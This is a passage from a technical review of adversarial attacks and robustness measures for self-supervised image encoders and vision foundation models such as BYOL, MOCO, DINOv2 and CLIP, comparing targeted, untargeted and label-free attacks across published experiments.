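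The jump from 1.05% to 37.88% suggests a different reason why untargeted attacks sometimes fail. Gowal and colleagues conclude that weak attacks during training cause gradient masking (also called obfuscated gradients), and they found self-supervised training more prone to this than ordinary adversarial training. The untargeted BYOL encoder in the TARO tests shows the usual sign of gradient masking, with 16.20% accuracy under PGD but 0.01% under AutoAttack.

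If so, the objective may be sound but the search for its maximum too short. A target could help by making the search easier, since it gives the attack a consistent direction from the first step. Comparing the attacks with and without a target at 10, 20 and 40 steps would test this. If the gap between them closed as the number of steps grew, the problem would be optimisation rather than the lack of a target. Kim and colleagues report results only for ten steps.

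This objection is weaker for SimSiam. Its untargeted baseline kept 24.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it didn't fail completely, and no independent result for the same method shows that it should have done better.

### What keeps the images apart

In the RoCL tests, Kim and colleagues got almost the same robust accuracy from a squared-error attack, which uses neither negatives nor a target, as from the contrastive attack. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that attacks need one or the other. It is compatible with a narrower claim about non-contrastive learning, because RoCL's training loss contained negatives whichever attack it used. The same tests also give TARO some support, because an attack on cosine similarity, the measure that BYOL and SimSiam use, led to a far less robust encoder.

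A stronger counterexample comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*. Their method, DeACL, splits training into two stages. The first trains an ordinary SimCLR encoder, without attacks, and freezes it. The second trains a new encoder $f$ to reproduce the frozen encoder's vector $z_1$ for each image, with the loss

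$$-\cos\big(f(x),z_1\big)-2\cos\big(f(x^{adv}),f(x)\big).$$

The attack takes five PGD steps to minimise the cosine similarity between $f(x^{adv})$ and $z_1$, a representation of the same image, with no negatives and no target. A ResNet18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 scored 45.31% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, nine points more than SimSiam with TARO, even though Kim and colleagues' argument implies that such an attack should make poor training examples. Zhang and colleagues credit part of their success to choosing settings such as augmentation separately for each stage, so the attack can't account for the whole difference. Still, the result shows that an untargeted attack on cosine similarity can produce very good training examples.

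DeACL trains a new encoder to match a fixed vector for each image, produced by a frozen encoder. The frozen encoder was trained with negative pairs, so its vectors are already spread out, and matching them keeps the new encoder's vectors spread out too. In BYOL and SimSiam, the target vectors change as the encoder trains. Training can then reduce every attack's effect on the features by moving all images closer together, but this also removes the differences that a linear head needs.

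Gowal and colleagues found that collapse became more likely when they also trained the online network to give matching outputs for a clean view and its attacked version. They point out that an encoder with constant output is perfectly robust to attack. TARO's training loss similarly encourages matching outputs for clean and attacked views.

This kind of partial collapse could explain why untargeted training also hurt clean accuracy so much, leaving BYOL at 72.65%. Moving views towards other images and then training the encoder to pull them back might counteract the collapse, because the encoder has to learn to tell the two images apart. This is conjecture, since Kim and colleagues don't measure how spread out the representations are. It is at least consistent with Ghofrani and Jamshidi's multi-crop method, which trained a fairly robust encoder without negative pairs but with a separate loss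 term against collapse.

### No measurement of attack strength

All the scores above are for encoders after training. Kim and colleagues do not report testing the untargeted and targeted attacks on the same frozen encoder and head, a comparison that would show which attack is stronger.

The TARO paper's closest evidence is a plot of attacked images in the representation space of an encoder trained with TARO. Untargeted examples lie close to clean images of the same class, while targeted ones lie near the class boundaries. This suggests that the targeted attack is stronger, at least on that encoder. But the plot covers only a few images from three classes, and it was drawn with t-SNE, which distorts distances. The untargeted examples also seem to have barely moved, which fits poorly with the idea that untargeted attacks end up at random positions.

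Kim and colleagues also claim that their model generates stronger black-box attacks than RoCL. That experiment compares the encoders used to compute the perturbations, so it can't isolate the effect of targeting. It's also unclear which model's attacks are stronger. If the table is read as its caption describes, a supervised network keeps 59.73% accuracy against RoCL's perturbations and 60.92% against TARO's, so RoCL's would be slightly stronger. The numbers match the text only if the rows and columns are swapped, and the difference is then less than half a percentage point.

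Shifting features in a direction unrelated to the classes can still change a fixed model's prediction. Suppose an attack can shift the features anywhere within an ellipse that extends 1 unit to the left and right but only 0.4 units up and down. An untargeted attack that maximises squared distance moves them 1 unit left or right, while an attack aimed at an image far above moves them 0.4 units up. If the head's decision boundary lies 0.3 units above the clean features, only the targeted attack changes the prediction. If the boundary instead lies 0.6 units to the right, the targeted attack fails, and the untargeted attack succeeds only if it moves the features right.

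Pushing the two views apart shifts the representation furthest, while aiming at another image shifts it in a more useful direction. Whether distance or direction matters more depends on the encoder and the head. Li and colleagues' untargeted squared-distance attack more than halved a fixed classifier's accuracy, so distance alone can do considerable damage. However, they ran it on a supervised network, not on BYOL or SimSiam.

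Undefended BYOL encoders would suit the comparison because they are easy to fool when the attacker has the labels. Çağatan and colleagues found that two of their PGD settings reduced a BYOL encoder's accuracy on ImageNet to less than 1%. If an untargeted two-view attack reduced accuracy to near that level, its poor results in training would have to come from how the encoder learns from the attack. If the untargeted attack left most predictions unchanged and a targeted attack did not, Kim and colleagues' explanation would have the direct support it currently lacks.

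## Measuring an encoder's robustness without labels

Petrov and Kwiatkowska attacked trained encoders without labels and measured the damage, a test that the TARO experiments lack. They wanted to assess the encoder without a downstream head, so they had no wrong predictions to count and had to define a successful attack in terms of the features.

### U-FGSM and U-PGD

Their attacks are FGSM and PGD with a distance $d$ between representations in place of the classification loss. (The U stands for "unsupervised".) Untargeted U-PGD starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

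$$\hat x_{u+1}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big[\hat x_u+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\hat x_u}\, d\big(f(\hat x_u),f(x)\big)\big]\Big),$$

where clip keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Untargeted U-FGSM takes a single step. Both are clean-reference attacks, so they use no second view and need a little noise to get started.

In the targeted versions, the attacker picks another image $x_j$ and uses gradient descent to reduce $d(f(\hat x_u),f(x_j))$, which moves the input's features towards those of $x_j$. TARO is similar but uses augmented views and a formula for choosing the target. In the experiments, $d$ is the Euclidean distance.

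### Judging an attack by distances and neighbours

A feature distance of 3 may be large in one encoder and negligible in another. The first measure therefore compares the distance between an image and its attacked version with the distances between different images:

$$q=\mathbb P_{x',x''}\big[d(f(x'),f(x''))\le d(f(\hat x),f(x))\big].$$

A quantile of 50% means the attack has moved the image as far from its original as two random images typically are from each other. For targeted attacks, Petrov and Kwiatkowska instead divide the distance to the target after the attack by the distance before it.

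Some regions of feature space are more crowded than others, and there even a short move can bring an image closer to a different one. The breakaway risk allows for this. It is the probability that the attacked image ends up closer to a random other image than to its own original:

$$\mathbb P_{x,x'}\big[d(f(\hat x),f(x'))<d(f(\hat x),f(x))\big].$$

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of attacked images whose closest clean image in the whole dataset is still their own original.

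The overlap risk involves two attacks. Suppose the attacker moves a photograph of a cat towards a car, and the photograph of the car towards the cat. The two overlap if the attacked car is now closer to the clean cat than the attacked cat is. If $x^{\to x'}$ stands for $x$ after an attack towards $x'$, the overlap risk is

$$\mathbb P_{x,x'}\big[d(f(x),f(x'^{\to x}))<d(f(x),f(x^{\to x'}))\big].$$

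None of these measures uses classes, so confusing one cat with another counts as a failure even though it makes no difference to a cat detector. Petrov and Kwiatkowska defend this choice by arguing that the attacked image looks the same as its original, so its features should stay closer to the original's than to those of any other image, however similar. This requirement makes sense for an image search engine but is stricter than a classifier needs.

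### Seven encoders under attack

Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested six self-supervised encoders and a supervised one, all based on ResNet50. They attacked 1,000 images from PASS, a dataset of photographs without people, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). MOCO, which appears twice in the table, is a contrastive method that keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches. The shift is the median quantile $q$ under untargeted U-PGD.

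| Encoder | Shift, 5 steps | Shift, 10 steps | Shift, 50 steps | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixPro | 14.35% | 85.60% | 99.90% | 0.190% | 39.65% |
| SimCLRv2 | 43.65% | 99.40% | 99.90% | 0.039% | 45.61% |
| MOCO, non-semantic negatives | 46.80% | 98.10% | 99.90% | 0.211% | 93.46% |
| MOCOv2 | 65.10% | 99.00% | 99.90% | 0.254% | 91.80% |
| SimSiam | 72.55% | 98.60% | 99.90% | 0.146% | 40.72% |
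| AMDIM | 81.30% | 98.50% | 99.90% | 0.414% | 34.30% |
| Supervised ResNet50 | 98.70% | 99.90% | 99.90% | 0.120% | 92.48% |

For every encoder, the typical attacked image after 50 steps is further from its original than 99.9% of image pairs are from each other. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is at most 0.1%. No encoder does best on every measure. AMDIM, for example, has the lowest overlap risk but the highest breakaway risk.

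The number of steps changes the ranking. SimCLRv2 is second best after five steps and second worst after ten. One reason is the step size of 0.001, which lets five steps move a pixel by at most 0.005 from its random starting value, a tenth of the budget. The small step size also limits the targeted attacks, which became less effective on all seven encoders when the budget was doubled to 0.10, whether they ran for 5, 10 or 50 steps. A thorough search can't do worse with a larger budget, because every perturbation it could use before is still allowed. Here the larger budget mainly added more random noise at the start, which the small steps couldn't compensate for.

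Nearest-neighbour accuracy is almost zero even though the breakaway risk is below half a percent, because a single closer image is enough to change the nearest neighbour. Among a million other images, a risk of 0.2% corresponds to 2,000 that are closer to the attacked image than its original is.

The attack moves an image's features further from the original than almost any two ordinary images are from each other. Yet the low breakaway risk means that more than 99.5% of other images are even further from the attacked features than the original is. The attack must therefore push most images out of the region where the encoder places ordinary photographs. This fits the complaint by Kim, Ha and colleagues that untargeted attacks can end up far from any real image.

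Part of the shift may be a change in the length of the feature vector, which Euclidean distance counts and some heads ignore. After 50 steps, the median cosine similarity between the attacked and original features was 0.04 for AMDIM but 0.73 for MOCO with non-semantic negatives, although both had reached the 99.9th percentile by distance. (Typical similarities between unrelated images also differ between encoders, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

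### Passing a cat off as a dog

Petrov and Kwiatkowska used an impersonation test to find out whether such attacks fool a real classifier. The attacker has the encoder but not the linear probe trained on it to classify ImageNet images. Starting with a photograph of a cat and one of a dog that the probe classifies correctly, the attacker uses targeted U-PGD to move each one's features towards the other's. On MOCOv2, the probe classified the attacked image as the other animal 34.20% of the time after 3 steps, 62.78% after 10 and 76.43% after 50. A label-free attack can often fool a classifier that the attacker has no access to, at least when the attacker can supply an example of the class to imitate.

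They then trained MOCOv2 for ten more epochs on attacked images, in three versions: one with targeted U-PGD, one with untargeted U-PGD, and one with PGD on MOCOv2's own contrastive loss. The contrastive-loss attack gave the best label-free scores:

| Measure | MOCOv2 | After training on the contrastive-loss attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, 50 untargeted steps | 99.90% | 3.40% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.00% | 64.40% |
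| Overlap risk | 91.80% | 0.00% |
| Impersonation success, 3 steps | 34.20% | 15.20% |
| Impersonation success, 10 steps | 62.78% | 54.59% |
| Impersonation success, 50 steps | 76.43% | 71.89% |
| Linear-probe accuracy, clean images | 67% | 57% |

The 50-step impersonation attack still succeeds 71.89% of the time, although impersonation looks nearly impossible from the first three rows alone. The encoder has also lost ten points of clean accuracy.

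Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the attack settings. Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured overlap with ten steps of 0.001, which can move a pixel by no more than 0.01 from its starting value. Their published examples of impersonation used 50 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.10, or about 25/255. If the success rates come from the same settings as those examples, an overlap risk of zero under the weak attack is little evidence of robustness to the much stronger one. The success rate after three steps more than halved, which agrees better with the label-free measures.

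The untrained encoders show a similar pattern. AMDIM, with the lowest overlap risk of the seven, was the second hardest to fool after 3 steps (23.2%) and the easiest after 50 (91.0%). MOCOv2 had one of the highest overlap risks but was the hardest to fool after 50 steps. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree and −1 when one reverses the other. The rank correlation between overlap risk and impersonation success, calculated from the published figures for the seven encoders, is about 0.5 at 3 steps and −0.3 at 50. Seven encoders are too few to rule out chance, but these figures show no sign that overlap risk predicts an encoder's robustness to the stronger, 50-step attack.

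Attack settings can't easily explain the results for MOCOv3, a transformer-based successor. Training on the contrastive-loss attack cut its overlap risk from 62.8% to 4.4%, but impersonation success rose from 21.0% to 22.7% after 3 steps, from 52.4% to 76.0% after 10, and from 90.2% to 95.4% after 50. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suspect the training was too gentle, perhaps because of a low learning rate. Gentle training could explain a small improvement, but not why the encoder became easier to fool.

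More generally, a head's prediction changes only when the shift in the features overcomes the margin between two classes, and label-free measures contain no information about that margin. If training makes the features harder to move but also brings the features of cats and dogs closer together, the measures may improve while the classifier becomes less robust.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska reply that the successful attacks on the trained MOCOv2 encoders visibly distort the images. On untrained encoders the perturbations look like noise, but on the trained ones they sometimes resemble features of the other animal, so a human checking the images could notice them. This is an improvement where somebody checks, though the paper gives only example images and no test with human viewers. Visible distortions also weaken the impersonation test, which was meant to use changes too small to alter what the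 image shows. The reply doesn't apply to MOCOv3, whose trained versions showed no such distortions.

Randomised smoothing provides better evidence that the training helped. This technique classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. A large enough majority guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation below a certain overall length changes the outcome. For a length of 0.935, the trained MOCOv2 encoders had about three times the certified accuracy of the original. However, the guarantee covers far smaller changes than those used in the impersonation examples. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 0.10 gives a perturbation with an overall length of about 39.

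Theory also provides some support for judging encoders without labels. Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, prove that an encoder's contrastive loss under attack gives an upper bound on its downstream loss under attack, averaged over tasks. A low enough label-free loss therefore implies good average robustness. But the encoder can still fail on a particular task, such as telling cats from dogs, and the bound applies to the contrastive loss, not the overlap or breakaway risk.

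### RVCL: checking every perturbation within a budget

Petrov and Kwiatkowska's results depend on how well the attack searches. Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, avoid this by proving that no perturbation within a budget can succeed. (They are not the Wang and Liu who analysed the temperature of the contrastive loss.) Their method, RVCL, takes an image $x$ and a negative $n$, and asks whether every perturbed version of $x$ remains more similar to $x$ than to $n$. In terms of cosine similarity, the condition is

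$$\Big(\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|}-\frac{f(n)}{\|f(n)\|}\Big)^{\!\top} f(x+\delta)>0\quad\text{for all }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The bracket doesn't depend on $\delta$, so it can serve as the weights of a linear layer on top of the encoder. This turns the problem into verifying a two-class classifier, for which tools already exist.

The largest budget that satisfies the condition is the encoder's robust radius for that pair. Computing it exactly is practical only for very small networks. Wang and Liu mostly use CROWN, a verifier that bounds each non-linear unit between two straight lines and uses these to calculate a lower bound on the left-hand side. If that bound is positive, the condition holds for that budget. A binary search then finds the largest budget that CROWN can verify, called the certified radius, which is never larger than the robust radius. Averaging the certified radius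 over many images and negatives gives a score for the encoder.

Wang and Liu trained small encoders with RoCL on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using increasing attack budgets. The label-free score, the certified radius of a linear head and the head's accuracy under PGD with labels all rose with the training budget. The result is encouraging, but the test is easy because the encoders in each comparison differed only in how strongly the attack perturbed their training images. Ranking encoders trained with different methods, as Petrov and Kwiatkowska tried to do, is harder.

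The score also varies between individual images. A blurred photograph of a deer had a much smaller radius than a clear one of a dog, presumably because the encoder places the deer closer to its negatives.

Wang and Liu's main theorem shows that the encoder's radius is an upper bound on the radius of a downstream head. A small encoder radius would therefore imply a fragile head, but a large one does not guarantee a robust head. On CIFAR-10, the encoder's average certified radius was about ten times the head's. For one encoder, about 90% of the images had certified radii between 0.044 and 0.093, or 11/255 to 24/255. Dividing these radii by ten suggests that a typical image was certifiably safe from attacks that use labels only up to about 1/255 or 2/255.

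Even the upper bound needn't hold for every head, because the proof compares probabilities from a fitted statistical distribution, not the boundaries of an actual classifier. Suppose the features of $x$ and $n$ lie 40° apart. RVCL's condition fails once the attack has turned the features of $x$ by 20°, halfway to those of $n$. A head with its boundary at 30° would still classify $x$ correctly at that point, so its radius would be larger than the encoder's.

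Verification also takes a lot of computing time, even though the encoders tested had only two to four convolutional layers. CROWN took 3.7 seconds on average to score a CIFAR-10 image against five negatives, while a tighter verifier took more than 15 minutes. Wang and Liu (2023) added a probabilistic version in *RVCL*. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) develops label-free certificates for encoders of graphs, such as networks of linked documents, and aims to extend the guarantees to downstream tasks.

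### Are self-supervised encoders easier to fool?

Training with labels might make an encoder more robust simply because it separates the classes better. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, compared supervised and contrastive encoders under attacks that use the labels. On CIFAR-10, they trained three ResNet50s for 1,000 epochs each and averaged the results over five runs. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, accuracy was 13.7% for the self-supervised encoder, 18.6% for an ordinary supervised one, and 24.3% for one trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which uses labels to decide which images are negatives.

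Gupta and colleagues blame false negatives, pairs of images from the same class that self-supervised training pushes apart. Pushing every image away from every other spreads the features evenly over a sphere, so the classes form loose clusters and many images lie near a boundary. Consistent with this, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class for the supervised contrastive encoder, but only 1.19 times for the self-supervised one.

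They also tested the explanation directly. During training, they stopped treating two images as a negative pair if their features were too similar, and made the threshold less strict as training progressed. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half the gap to the supervised contrastive encoder. The CIFAR-100 results also fit the explanation. With 100 classes, only about 1% of random negatives are false, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10, and the gap was just 3.2 points (8.7% against 11.9%).

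Removing false negatives helped adversarially trained encoders less. At 8/255, RoCL's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 40.8% to 43.1%, and ACL's from 39.8% to 41.3%. The RoCL baseline is surprisingly high given that two other groups measured less than 30% for a ResNet18.

Class separation also helps explain why label-free measures can mislead. In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's tests, the supervised ResNet50's features moved further in five steps than any other encoder's. But if its classes are further apart, it can tolerate larger shifts before a prediction changes.

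Çağatan and colleagues report the opposite result for ImageNet, and say that it contradicts the 2022 paper. Their 2025 benchmark uses two types of attack: one computes a separate perturbation for each image, and the other a single universal perturbation for all images. They conclude that self-supervised encoders are consistently more robust than a supervised one. Their figures are more mixed than that, and for the encoders that both papers tested as ResNet50s, the two largely agree:

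| ResNet50 encoder | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.25/255 (2022) | Average accuracy over all attacks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 16.16% | 34.5% |
| BYOL | 17.34% | 38.9% |
| SwAV | 10.81% | 32.6% |
| SimCLR | 4.41% | 32.1% |

In both papers, BYOL scores higher than the supervised encoder, while SwAV and SimCLR score lower. SimCLR looks more robust than the supervised encoder in the 2025 benchmark only because Çağatan and colleagues emphasise the percentage drop from clean accuracy. SimCLR's clean accuracy is 68.9% and the supervised encoder's is 76.1%, so SimCLR has the smaller drop (53% against 55%) even though it classifies fewer attacked images correctly. Four of the seven self-supervised encoders have higher accuracy under attack than the supervised one.

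The papers differ most on MoCoV3 (also written MOCOv3) and DINO, which uses no negatives. Gupta and colleagues found that DINO was fairly robust and MoCoV3 was not, as their explanation predicts. Çağatan and colleagues found that MoCoV3 was the most robust of all, with 40.5% average accuracy under attack, and that DINO had the largest drop under attacks on individual images. But Gupta and colleagues tested the transformer versions, while these 2025 figures are for ResNet50s. Çağatan and colleagues also found that switching to a transformer makes MoCoV3 less robust and DINO more robust, so the architecture may account for much of the disagreement.

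The MoCoV3 result is evidence against a simple rule that negatives make an encoder fragile. Accuracy fell under attack by 71% for the first version of MoCo, 52% for the second and 46% for the third, although all three train with negatives. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the smaller drops to the second version's non-linear projector and the third version's prediction head. This attribution is uncertain because the published encoders they compared also differ in augmentation and batch size.

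The advantage of self-supervised encoders also depends on the downstream task. For segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, attacks lowered the score by 78% with the supervised encoder and by 73% to 76% with the self-supervised ones. For detecting people in photographs, they lowered it by 79% with the supervised encoder and by 75% to 85% with the self-supervised ones. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the parts added to the encoder for these tasks may matter more than the encoder's robustness.

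## Attacks on foundation models whose later use is unknown

Developers build classifiers, search engines and captioning systems on large public image encoders, known as vision foundation models. DINOv2, for example, is a self-supervised encoder whose largest version has 1.1 billion weights. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images and can classify images without a trained head, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding.

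When many systems share an encoder, one perturbed image may disturb all of them. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked photographs to spoil the captions from OpenFlamingo, which connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model. LLaVA uses the same encoder with a different language model. LLaVA's caption score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, fell from 115.5 on clean photographs to 25.5 on the ones attacked for OpenFlamingo. That attack used correct captions as labels and needed access to all of OpenFlamingo, so an attacker who has only the encoder needs a label-free attack instead.

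### Lowering the similarity to the clean features

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked 18 public encoders from seven self-supervised methods, including DINOv2. All 18 are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and output one feature vector per patch, plus a "class token" that summarises the whole image. The attacker chooses which of these vectors to disturb. If $f(x)$ stands for them and $\mu$ for their average over a set of ordinary images, the attack looks for

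$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\;f(x)-\mu\big).$$

This is a clean-reference attack, like U-PGD, and uses no augmented views. It runs 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. To compare attacks fairly, Pulfer and colleagues also fix the average distortion, in most tests at a root-mean-square change of 2.55 on the 0–255 scale.

Their printed algorithm starts from the clean image, where the gradient should be zero, and they don't discuss this. If their program uses only the sign of the gradient, as PGD normally does, rounding errors could be enough to move the attack away from the clean image.

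### Why the attack subtracts the mean

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two feature vectors from the origin. In some encoders, the features of all images cluster well away from the origin, so the features of any two images point in nearly the same direction, whatever the images show.

Suppose the mean feature is $(10,0)$ and an image has the features $(10,1)$, so it differs from the mean only in the second coordinate. An attack could shift the features by 2 to $(10,-1)$, reversing what is distinctive about the image, or to $(10,3)$, exaggerating it. Without centring, the cosine similarities to the clean features are 0.980 and 0.982, so the reversal lowers similarity barely more than the exaggeration does. Subtracting the mean first changes the similarities to −1 and 1.

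Centring made little difference in Pulfer and colleagues' own test, although they call it necessary. They trained linear heads and attacked images from Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. Centring lowered accuracy from 9.2% to 6.2% for MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches. For the other three encoders, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points. One of these was DINO, where centring should have helped a lot because the mean feature is far from the origin. The budget may have been too large to show a difference, since the attack without centring had already cut DINO's accuracy from 85.0% to 5.6%.

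### One perturbed image, two tasks

The main experiment compares these attacks with attacks designed for one task. Pulfer and colleagues trained two heads on a frozen DINOv2 encoder, one to classify photographs and one to segment them. The segmentation score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, with 100 for a perfect match. These are the results for the smallest DINOv2:

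| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Label-free, on the class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Label-free, on the patch features | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Label-free, on both | 2.0% | 13.3 |
| Made for classification | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Made for segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2 |

The label-free attack on the patch features comes close to the best result on both tasks. The attack made for segmentation leaves 40.6% of the classifications correct, which supports the argument that task-specific attacks carry over poorly. But the attack made for classification carries over well, damaging segmentation about as much as the label-free attack on the class token does. So for these two tasks, the label-free attack's main practical advantage is that it needs no head, rather than that it works on tasks where other attacks fail.

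On the next larger DINOv2 model, the label-free attack on patch features lowered the segmentation score to 7.5, while the attack designed for segmentation lowered it to 8.9. A perfect search for the worst segmentation would lower the score at least as much as an attack that ignores the task, so these task-specific attacks aren't the strongest possible.

The attack also reduced performance on other tasks. In image retrieval, which here means finding other photographs of the same building, the smallest DINOv2 scored 82.1 on the easy queries before the attack and 0.6 after it. The largest did slightly better, falling from 85.2 to 7.4. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a version of ImageNet fell from 55.95% to 0.03%. PaliGemma, a model that writes captions and answers questions about images, saw its caption score fall from 131.4 to 16.4, although the attack used only its image encoder and never ran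 its much larger language model. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, perhaps because some answers can be guessed from the question.

A further test on DINOv2 shows that more disagreement doesn't always reduce accuracy more. Attacking the class token in the last layer almost reversed its direction, giving a similarity of −0.8 with the clean token, and left 7.5% of classifications correct. Attacking it one layer earlier only brought the final similarity to about zero, yet accuracy was slightly lower, at 6.2%. Attacking the last layer's patch features left the class token at a similarity of −0.3 and reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which may be partly due to the classification head if it uses patch features as well as the class token. Attacks on the middle layers were much weaker, leaving up to 91.1% of classifications correct.

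### When the target isn't the same encoder

A developer may adapt the downloaded encoder instead of leaving it frozen. Pulfer and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA, a cheaper method, keeps the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The attacker still computes the perturbation on the public version:

| Encoder | Accuracy if frozen | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
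|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA offers little protection, but full fine-tuning removes most of the threat. The imagined clinic with the skin lesion classifier would be vulnerable if it trained only a head or used LoRA, and fairly safe from this attack if it retrained the whole encoder. Full fine-tuning probably helps because the attacker's copy of the weights is then out of date. An attacker who obtained the new weights could still attack the fine-tuned encoder directly.

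Perturbations also rarely transferred between different public encoders at the usual distortion level. Transfer was somewhat more likely between encoders from the same family, but still unreliable.

### Attacking the attention weights

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, target a different part of the network, the attention mechanism. In each layer of a transformer, every patch receives information from the other patches, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. Each row of the attention matrix contains the weights for one patch, which sum to 1.

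Let $A$ be the last layer's attention matrix for the clean image and $A'$ the matrix for the perturbed one. The attack minimises the average product of matching entries, added up over the layer's several attention matrices:

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\sum_{\text{matrices}}\operatorname{mean}_{r,c}\big(A_{rc}\,A'_{rc}\big).$$

The product is small when patches that received a lot of attention in the clean image receive little in the perturbed one. The attack therefore shifts attention to patches that would otherwise receive little.

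This is again a clean-reference attack, but unlike the cosine objective it has a usable gradient at the start. Suppose one patch gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two others. The sum of products with the clean weights begins at $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers it to 0.54, while changing them to 0.8 and 0.2 raises it to 0.62. Identical weights don't give the highest possible value, so the gradient is generally not zero there. (It vanishes if the attention is perfectly even.)

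Silva and colleagues combine this loss with the distance between the clean and perturbed features, and rebalance the two terms at every iteration. They credit an earlier method, EmbedAttack, with introducing plain PGD on a transformer's features. As printed, their attack minimises a sum that includes the distance, which would pull the perturbed features back towards the clean ones. They describe the opposite aim, so a minus sign is probably missing.

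The attack runs for 250 iterations. The table shows its results at a budget of 2/255 for classification and 8/255 for all other tasks. Segmentation and depth estimation use the smallest DINOv2. For captioning, Silva and colleagues attacked CLIP's image encoder and tested BLIP-2, a captioning model built on that encoder.

| Task and measure | No attack | Features | Attention | Both | Made for the task |
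|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, attack success | – | 97.9% | 86.4% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Segmentation, score from 0 to 1 | 0.420 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Depth estimation, error | 0.49 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 2.60 |
| Captioning, score | 1.291 | 0.194 | 0.079 | 0.072 | – |

Attacking the features works better for classification, which depends on a summary of the whole image, while attacking attention works better for tasks such as segmentation, which depend on knowing what is in each part of the image. Depth estimation fits this pattern only weakly on the small encoder, but on the next larger one the error was 1.35 with the attention attack and 1.07 with the feature attack. The attack designed for depth raises the error far more than the feature, attention or combined attacks. A label-free attack can therefore match a specialised one on some tasks and fall well short on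 others, and the attacker can't tell in advance which kind of task the encoder will be used for.

Silva and colleagues compared their combined attack with the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA), which uses an image's correct caption, on matching images with captions. Both attacks changed only the image, with a perturbation limit of 2/255. On the Flickr30K dataset, CLIP failed to rank a correct caption first for 99.14% of images under the combined attack and 94.11% under SGA. So knowing the caption gave SGA no advantage here, although the two methods also differ in their optimisers and numbers of steps.

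### What a second augmented view would add

No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have compared a two-view attack with a clean-reference attack on DINOv2 or CLIP, although a small ablation in an appendix would be easy to miss. Existing evidence only suggests what such a comparison would find.

The starting gradient from a second view would matter little to an attack with 50 or 250 steps. The second view's influence on the attack's direction would depend on the augmentation. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) reports that flipping an image or changing its brightness or contrast barely shifts CLIP's features, while blurring it, distorting its colours or deleting blocks of pixels shifts them more. Distorting the colours would therefore create a larger starting disagreement than flipping the image, though not necessarily one that matters to the downstream task.

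Averaging over augmentations while computing the perturbation looks more promising. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their attack fails when the image is resized or flipped, though they give no figures. This is a serious practical weakness because most systems resize an image before encoding it. Expectation over transformation was designed for this problem and could be combined with their objective, whether the reference is the clean image or another view.

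In the closest experiment, Pulfer and colleagues optimised their label-free objective on an encoder called iBOT, then tested the resulting images on other encoders. They used SIA, an attack that computes gradients on copies of the image with randomly transformed blocks. They allowed more distortion than usual, a root-mean-square change of about 6.4 steps on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack computed on iBOT | iBOT | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
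|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1% | 75.1% | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| SIA | 0.5% | 17.9% | 13.5% | 39.2% |

The figures are classification accuracies, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Transforming the image made the perturbation far more effective on encoders that the attacker hadn't used, and hardly less effective on iBOT. SIA helped an attack with labels about as much, so the benefit isn't specific to label-free attacks. It also doesn't depend on using a second view as the reference. The experiment supports augmenting the image under attack, but doesn't show whether the reference should be augmented too.

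SGA also uses augmented images, and its perturbations transferred somewhat better than those of Silva and colleagues. Against a version of CLIP with a convolutional encoder, SGA pushed the correct caption out of first place for 11.24% of images, compared with 6.39% for Silva and colleagues' combined attack. But SGA also changed the captions in that test, so the difference can't be attributed to augmentation. *ATAC* (2025) and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) compare several augmented views of an image on CLIP, but they do so to undo attacks.

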